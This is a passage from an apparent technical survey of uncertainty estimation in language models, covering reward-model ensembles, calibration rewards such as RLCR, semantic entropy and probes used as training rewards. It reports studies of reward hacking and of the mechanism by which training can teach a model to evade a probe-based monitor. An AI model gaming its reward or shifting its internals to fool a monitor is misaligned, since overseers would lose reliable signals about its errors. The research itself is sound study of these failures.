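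Disagreement over paraphrases can also persist because training targeted something else. Chua and colleagues gave their models ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the answers varied. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training, about the same as an even split between two answers, and 1.10 bits after BCT. The control model also reached 1.10 bits, so learning to ignore hints had little effect on sensitivity to paraphrasing. They did not test whether this disagreement still indicated errors.

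Comparing a model's answers with those of other models may help catch errors that it makes under every wording. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added this comparison to a model's own sample disagreement and raised the AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, averaged over five models. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes this to questions with several acceptable answers. Shared misconceptions could also reduce the gain, since comparing models that all answer "Sydney" would not reveal the error.

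## Do ensembles of reward models hold up when their disagreement is penalised?

Comparing several models can expose an error that one model makes every time, so developers have tried the same idea on reward models, whose scores stand in for human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

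1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Disagreement among reward models reflects uncertainty in the judges, not in the policy.

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, but RLHF moves the policy away from such answers and towards ones the reward model scores too highly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declines, which researchers call overoptimisation.

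### Two cautious ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average of an ensemble's scores with two more cautious rewards. One is the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

Suppose three reward models score three answers, and λ is 1. Answer C is a bad answer that all three overrate.

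| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

B ranks higher than A under the average, but A ranks higher under both cautious rules. This change helps if B's two high scores are mistakes and hurts if its low score is the mistake. Neither cautious rule stops C from ranking first, as it does under the average, because its scores have no variance to penalise.

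### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used Gao's set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

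The first test used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

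Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but needed a KL penalty to stop it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no visible loss of performance, whereas a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed 0.2 and ended with a clearly lower gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when the reward included the penalty for disagreement. The policy evidently learned to avoid answers that divided the ensemble, and the better gold scores suggest that this was mostly a real improvement. The variance alone couldn't have shown that, because it would also have stayed low if the policy had moved to answers like C.

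Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that policies do move to such answers. They used real annotations instead of a gold model's preferences, and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pre-trained five T5 models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" has five members with different pre-training seeds, while members of a "finetune ensemble" share their pre-training and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

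All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed once outputs were optimised against them. Two reward models with different pre-training picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. During RLHF, their rankings of the policy's answers drifted further apart, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. So disagreement grows as a policy's answers become less familiar to the reward models, and it grows more when the ensemble members have less in common.

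This made pretrain ensembles better at selecting outputs. In best-of-n selection on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. Evaluation by a separate language model revealed more reward hacking (high scores without real quality), so the first evaluator probably shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

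Even the pretrain ensembles missed several hacks. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about 50% of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Every ensemble member scored these changes highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles register uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

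Their results are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues, and probably closer to what happens in practice. Human raters may share a mild preference for length or lists, which every reward model trained on their choices can learn, whereas randomly flipped labels do not favour any particular style of answer.

### Is the penalty better than a plain average?

Most of the benefit seems to come from having several reward models, and little from penalising their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between ways of combining scores. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, repeated the comparison with five judges that chose among 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The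 chosen solution was correct on 12 problems with the plain average, 13 with either the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, and 9 with the best single judge. This is a weak test, since the small model that wrote the candidates was right only 3% of the time, but it gives no reason to prefer the penalty.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold model's scores. On ordinary answers from the starting policy it was −0.05, so a penalty there would mostly add noise. On answers from a policy trained to score highly with one reward model and badly with the other, it was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a good warning only when it is large, so they call a direct penalty "not ideal". The −0.70 also comes from a policy trained to increase disagreement, so it may not hold for a policy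 penalised for disagreement.

One method uses disagreement between reward models to find training data, rather than penalising the disagreement. An attacking policy searches for answers that one reward model overrates and another rejects, and about 1,000 of these are added to the preference data as bad examples. RLHF against the retrained reward model ran two to three times as long before quality fell.

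The size of the penalty is another difficulty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

reward = −β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

where r is a member's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They propose using the weight of the KL penalty for β, which would save developers from having to tune λ.

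For answer B, a β of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and the full formula gives 0.66, compared with 0.67 from the variance penalty. At a β of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used for their KL penalty, λ would be 50. The full formula then gives 0.36, just above the lowest score, but the variance penalty gives −3.3, far below any member's score. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in their variance measurements. Hahami and colleagues say that the two uses of β need not share a value, so the formula is more useful for explaining the rules than for choosing λ.

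The variance is also hard to estimate from so few members. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate from K reward models has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models.

Fresh human feedback helps more than combining old reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers each time. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds was not significantly better than using the newest one. Training a single reward model on all the accumulated preferences worked best. With larger reward models, though, taking the average or the lowest score across the ensemble worked nearly as well, so these experiments, which used small models (70 and 160 million parameters), may understate what ensembles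 can do. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every method.

### One reward model that estimates its own uncertainty

Running five reward models throughout training takes a lot of computation, and some recent work estimates uncertainty with just one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still subtracts a penalty in best-of-n selection, but bases it on an estimate of how unusual an answer is instead of on disagreement between models.

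Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores. They turn the width of that range into a noise variance and multiply the answer's effect on training by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, the answer has a fifth of its usual effect. A high but uncertain score then influences the policy only weakly, whereas a variance penalty could turn it into a low score.

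To test the ranges, Pan and colleagues kept the least uncertain half of the answers and checked how well the predicted scores explained the human ratings. On the HelpSteer dataset, the new model explained 54% of the variance in ratings, compared with 40% for an ensemble. But these tests used fixed datasets, and the guarantee on the ranges assumes that new answers resemble those used for calibration. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that policy training may break this assumption. They leave broader tests within RLHF to future work, so it isn't yet known whether the estimates remain better when a policy is optimised against them.

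### Errors that the members share

Afrin and Shihab work out what disagreement can measure. Suppose J reward models are right on average, their errors each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

For five members and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
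|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The more the members share their errors, the less they disagree and the less reliable their average is, so a developer who treats low disagreement as a sign of safety would be most confident in the least reliable ensemble. Adding members doesn't fix this, because the error variance of the average can't fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between members' errors and σ² is the error variance of each member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking by bringing the reward closer to the true one, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the members share.

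One also can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. All three members would score answer C at 0.9 if it were worth 0.9, but also if it were worth 0.2 and every member overrated it by 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, separating the two cases takes outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

Disagreement stays informative under optimisation only to the extent that the members' errors are independent. Penalising disagreement steers the policy away from answers that only one member overrates. The overrated answers that remain are increasingly ones the members agree on, and disagreement can't distinguish these from good answers. If each of five members has a 0.1 probability of overrating a given bad answer, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent and once in ten when their errors are identical.

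The members of ensembles that have been measured are far from independent. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models used as judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Afrin and Shihab estimate that their four-member panels were worth about 1.5 independent members. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were bound to miss shared errors, because they searched for answers on which reward models disagree. The attacks therefore don't show that reward models are independent, even though they found quite different weaknesses in three leading ones: one overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, another overrated text with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

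Drawing the members from different model families does not remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a reward from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Each evaluator gave the probability that a solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. This already penalises disagreement heavily when one evaluator gives a much lower probability than the others. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 average 0.68, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29.

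Training with several evaluators was smoother than with the model as its only evaluator, but it still collapsed in the same way, with reward rising as accuracy fell. The policy had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed whether or not the answer was right. In a separate run with the model as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy fell only slightly.

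## Can a model be trained to report its confidence accurately?

Known answers, which stabilized the evaluator in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, can also be used to train the uncertainty signal itself. Damani and colleagues do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which uses the reward introduced earlier, correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

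### Why accurate reports earn the most

In symbols, the reward for one answer is

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. The average is

p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the best report is the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that on questions like the one about Launcelot Gobbo, a model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 20%. With accurate reports, the average reward is 0.49 for the first choice and 0.04 for the second. If the model gives its second choice and states 90% confidence, the average reward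 falls to −0.45.

The reward does weaken the incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. In ordinary RLVR, either improvement would add 0.10.

### Why other scoring rules can fail

Squared error is only one of the proper scoring rules, and some of the others don't work in its place. The log score charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its best report is also the true probability. With the same credit of 1 for a right answer, an accurate report earns on average

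p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The table compares this with RLCR and with squared error used alone, assuming accurate reports throughout.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Log score plus credit for being right | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

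A model can always score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the log score, this beats an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least a 65% chance of being right. Tripling the credit for right answers lowers that threshold to about 13%, but no finite credit removes it, because the log score's penalty for a right answer given with low confidence has no upper limit. The squared-error penalty is never more than 1, so a credit of 1 is enough to remove the threshold. A credit of one half is too small, because an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right would then score lower than one that is certain to be wrong.

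Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment. A model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. The model trained with the log score gave that answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. The model trained with squared error made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

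The log score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where training with it gave 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues think the risk depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also included a ready-made wrong answer, which probably made the shortcut easier to find.

Training with a squared-error reward and no credit for correctness did collapse on HotpotQA. A model already trained with RLVR began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Applying that reward only to the part of the response where the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence kept accuracy at 62.0% and brought the ECE to 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right, but not which answers were right.

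### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of them missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They trained it separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained a second model to judge the RLVR model's answers.

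| Training data | Signal | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
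| Mathematics | RLVR, stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, answer probability | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR, stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Stated confidence improved with this training. It was useless for ranking answers after RLVR but moderately useful after RLCR, and accuracy on questions similar to the training ones was only slightly lower with RLCR (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, and 72.7% against 72.9% in mathematics). On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer probability still ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence (0.72 against 0.69), even though it was overconfident and hadn't been trained as a confidence signal, but it did worse on other datasets.

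The drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement on HotpotQA. RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. Most of the improvement in Brier score could therefore have come from correcting the average level of confidence, and only a small part required telling right answers from wrong ones.

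The average ECE on the six other datasets was 0.21, less than half the RLVR model's but still large. A model overconfident by that much at every confidence level would be right about 59% of the time when it stated 80% confidence. The error also varied between datasets. The RLVR model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where about 90% of its answers were right.

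Damani and colleagues also checked the model's confidence on questions with only one correct answer. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be correct, the total should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted each other.

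The reward mattered more than the written analysis. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 without the analysis, compared with 0.34 for an RLVR model that wrote the same kind of analysis. The gains varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the AUROC reached just 0.58.

### Confidence that stays on a few values

The derivation shows which report earns the most reward, but reinforcement learning only reinforces reports that the model samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) found that three recent models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong.

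They show that the push on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 90% confidence in 98% of cases and 30% in the other 2%. The squared-error reward averages −0.57 for the first report and −0.21 for the second, so the second is clearly better. But the push towards it is

0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563) = 0.007

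where −0.563 is the average reward over both reports. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model kept using a small set of confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They report that ECE fell during training while AUROC did not improve. In their test results, however, AUROC averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems rose from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82 after RLCR. The clustering evidently limits how much the model learns about its errors but doesn't stop it from learning.

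The remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is 0.9 for a right attempt and 0.4 for a wrong one. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, so low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns its confidence from all the attempts but imitates only the reasoning in the right ones.

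| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning alone improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks but made the ranking worse. The combination was best on every measure, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern of improvement with four other methods that reward calibration. Still, the expected calibration error (ECE) on other tasks stayed between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five methods.

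Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, instead of having the model write a number. The confidence is the high token's share of their combined probability. If the high token's score (logit) exceeds the low token's by 0.85, the confidence is 70%. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error directly, without waiting for the model to sample a better report. Fan and colleagues found that models trained to write their confidence as a number, including with RLCR, in effect used fewer than ten distinct values, so right and wrong answers often shared the same one. Their method used the full range, and they report that it had the best calibration among the methods they compared on mathematics and code.

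### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. Their reward starts from RLCR and subtracts a further penalty:

- if the answer is right, a·(answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- if the answer is wrong, b·(reasoning confidence)²

The weights a and b set the strength of each term. The aim is to allow high confidence only when the answer and the reasoning both seem sound.

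The combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer confidence. Its second term rewards low reasoning confidence, and its first term then pulls the answer confidence down towards the reasoning confidence. With both weights at 1, the answer confidence that maximizes the reward is p / (1 + p·(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 70%, the model does best by reporting 58%. Smaller weights bring the reported figure closer to 70%, but it stays too low as long as both weights are positive. This bias is a flaw where training already gives good calibration, but it may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

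The results after training on mathematics partly fit that explanation.

| Model and method | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
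| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC improved Qwen2.5-7B's calibration but not its ranking, and lowering the model's confidence on every answer would have a similar effect. The model's stated confidence was still little better than chance at finding errors. With Qwen3-8B, ranking improved too, by 0.03 on unfamiliar tasks and from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics.

Lee and Lee also tested the two terms separately on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty on wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, while the term for right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. In theory, the penalty doesn't change which answer confidence is optimal, because it involves only the reasoning confidence. It may work indirectly, if training a model to write a lower reasoning confidence also lowers its answer confidence.

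### Does stated confidence catch up with internal signals?

A model may have information about its errors that it doesn't express. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that calibration training mainly improves how well a model translates an existing internal signal into a stated number. After such training, the model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its activations at the confidence token were arranged more smoothly from low to high confidence.

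If the translation were complete, a probe on the activations would add no information. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. They reproduced the training method of Ma and colleagues, which rewards the confidence separately from the answer, and then fitted a probe to the trained model's activations just before its final answer. The test used 580 answers to 145 competition problems that were harder than the probe's training problems.

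| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | ECE, probe | ECE, best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After this training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe's advantage in ranking answers shrank by more than half after training but remained. Both before and after training, the best competing signal for ranking was the probability of the response's tokens, so stated confidence ranked answers no better than token probability did. After Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the trained model's stated confidence, it was slightly better calibrated than the probe. The probe ranked answers better after training than before, so calibration training did not remove the internal signal.

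They also studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model trained with a method similar to RLVR. On familiar questions, its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as a probe did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both, but the probe's calibration error was less than half that of the stated confidence. On questions drawn from a different news source, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587.

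Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used the gap between the two signals for training. They fitted a probe on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers, and on four sets of factual questions its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. They then had Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode answer questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses. If a response named York as the first UK European City of Culture with 85% confidence and the probe gave 66%, the training example contained York and 66%. (The right answer is Glasgow.)

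On the trivia questions, the new model's ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original reasoning model. On the other datasets, it was 0.113, compared with 0.542. Replacing the confidence with the model's actual success rate on each question worked less well, even though that rate was a better estimate of accuracy. Xi and colleagues suggest that success rates also vary for reasons that the model's activations don't reflect, so a model can only memorise that variation.

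The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Among several answers to the same question, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only about 0.65, and picking the highest-scoring answer was about as good as a majority vote. Consistent with this, giving every answer to a question the same average score lowered the ECE on other datasets a little further, to 0.099. The confidence of a model trained this way can help users decide whether to trust it on a question, but is little help in choosing between two conflicting answers.

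### Using semantic entropy as a training target

An older approach trains a model to abstain when its sampled answers disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computed their semantic entropy. They trained the model to say "I don't know the answer" if the entropy was above a chosen threshold, and to give its usual answer otherwise. The ten answers about Gobbo had an entropy of 0.80, so the model would learn to abstain on that question with a threshold of 0.5 and to answer it with a threshold of 1.

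These targets require no known answers, but Tjandra and colleagues did use known answers to choose the threshold. They scored each model by its distance from one that answers every question correctly:

√( [I² + (D − C)²] / (2·D²) )

where D is the number of questions, C the number answered correctly and I the number answered incorrectly. Accuracy on attempted questions alone would not penalise needless abstention. A model that attempts all of 2,500 questions and gets 70% right has a distance of 0.30, while one that attempts only ten, also with 70% right, has a distance of 0.71. By this measure, the method reduced errors by up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers and 8.7% for short ones, compared with two earlier ways of training models to abstain.

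The method can't correct errors that the samples agree on. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will be trained to answer "Sydney". Successful training would also leave semantic entropy with less to detect, because the model would no longer answer most of the questions where entropy was high.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) addresses those unanimous errors. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, about 12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer. They also used DPO to make a model prefer a list of varied wordings over a list of near copies. All the training answers to a question have the same meaning, so neither method rewards disagreement about facts.

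The effect was still larger on wrong answers. With the threshold set to pass 80% of right answers, semantic entropy missed 33.7% of errors on NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into Google, before fine-tuning and 19.0% after. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. One plausible reason is that a model can reword an answer it has learned without changing the meaning, but when it hasn't learned the answer, varying the wording leads it to a different name.

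Li and colleagues tested three models on three datasets. Averages of their results are below, with accuracy shown for TriviaQA, where it changed the most.

| Fine-tuning | AUROC of semantic entropy, nine tests | Accuracy on TriviaQA, three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| Standard SFT | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| SFT on varied wordings | 0.749 | 58.5% |
| DPO for varied wordings | 0.746 | 65.8% |
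| SFT, then DPO, for varied wordings | 0.761 | 58.4% |

Standard SFT, with no attempt to increase variety, accounts for about half of the largest gain. The loss of accuracy also complicates the comparison, since a model that gets more questions wrong may be making new errors that are easier to detect. DPO used alone gives the clearest evidence because it raised the average AUROC by 0.034 without reducing accuracy on TriviaQA. In the other cases, a developer might avoid the loss by answering with the original model and using the fine-tuned one only to detect errors. Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's semantic entropy also helped predict errors in the original model's answers.

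### What the training can and can't guarantee

The guarantee behind RLCR depends on p, how often an answer is right among the training questions that the model can't tell apart. If the model learns the best possible report, its confidence will equal p. On different questions, the same kind of answer may be right more or less often, and the training gives the model no reason to adjust. The calibration of base models depends on a similar condition, since it comes from predicting text like that seen in pre-training.

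Some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar datasets, but the amount is hard to predict. After RLCR, the average ECE on such datasets was 0.21 in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment and 0.31 in Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which used a newer model. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers from the new domain can measure this error and rescale the confidence to reduce it, although rescaling helps little when the AUROC is 0.54.

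A model whose confidence is scored against known answers learns to predict the chance that the grader will accept its answer. That is close to the chance of being right only if the grader makes few mistakes. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong.

Many questions have no known answer to grade against. A developer could instead grade against the majority answer among the model's own samples. The mathematics would work just as well, but p would be the chance of agreeing with that majority. If every sample said Sydney, the best report would be 100%, whether or not Sydney was correct.

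## Can a probe serve as a reward and still work as a monitor?

A probe can grade answers without relying on the model's own majority vote. A developer pays for careful fact-checking of just one batch of answers, fits a probe to the results, and uses it to score as many new answers as training requires. Xi and colleagues used probe scores as examples for a model to imitate. The scores can also serve as a reward or penalty in training, and the developer will usually want to keep using probes to flag errors afterwards.

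### Two ways a probe can enter training

Let πθ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y. Let r(y) be the ordinary reward, and let s(y, θ) be the probe's score, which is high when the activations suggest that the answer is false. If the penalty has weight λ, the average reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y πθ(y)·[r(y) − λ·s(y, θ)]

The weights appear twice, because they determine both which answers the model gives and which activations the probe sees. The product rule, together with the identity ∇πθ = πθ·∇ln πθ, gives

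∇J = E[(r(y) − λ·s(y, θ))·∇ln πθ(y)] − λ·E[∇s(y, θ)]

The first term makes high-reward answers more likely. The second keeps the answers fixed and changes their activations in whatever direction lowers the probe's score.

If the developer puts the probe's score in the loss and lets gradients pass through the probe, training follows the second term. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first term. They treat the reward as a number computed after the answer is finished, so no gradients pass through the probe.

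Suppose a model names Shylock as Gobbo's master with probability 0.7 and Antonio with probability 0.3, and the probe gives these answers falsehood scores of 0.15 and 0.60. With a reward of 1 minus the score, the policy gradient on the log-odds of Shylock is

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.09

This makes Shylock more likely. If the gradient instead passes through a linear probe with weights w, the slope of Antonio's score with respect to the activations is 0.60 × 0.40 × w, or 0.24w. Moving the activations against w lowers the score for "Antonio" even if the model keeps giving that answer.

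The argument rules out a direct push on the activations, but not other failures. The policy gradient favours whatever earns a high reward, so if the probe had scored Antonio at 0.05, training would have favoured Antonio. The model's representations can also drift, as they can without a probe in the reward. If the probe reads the model being trained, any drift that lowers its scores raises the reward. Models have evaded monitors both when gradients passed through the probe and when the probe supplied only a score.

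A developer can remove the second problem by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model. The copy processes the trained model's answer, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score is then s(y, θ₀) with θ₀ fixed, so a given answer gets the same score throughout training and the second term of the gradient is zero. The first problem remains, because a score from the copy can be wrong as easily as one from the original.

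### Rewarding corrections with a frozen copy

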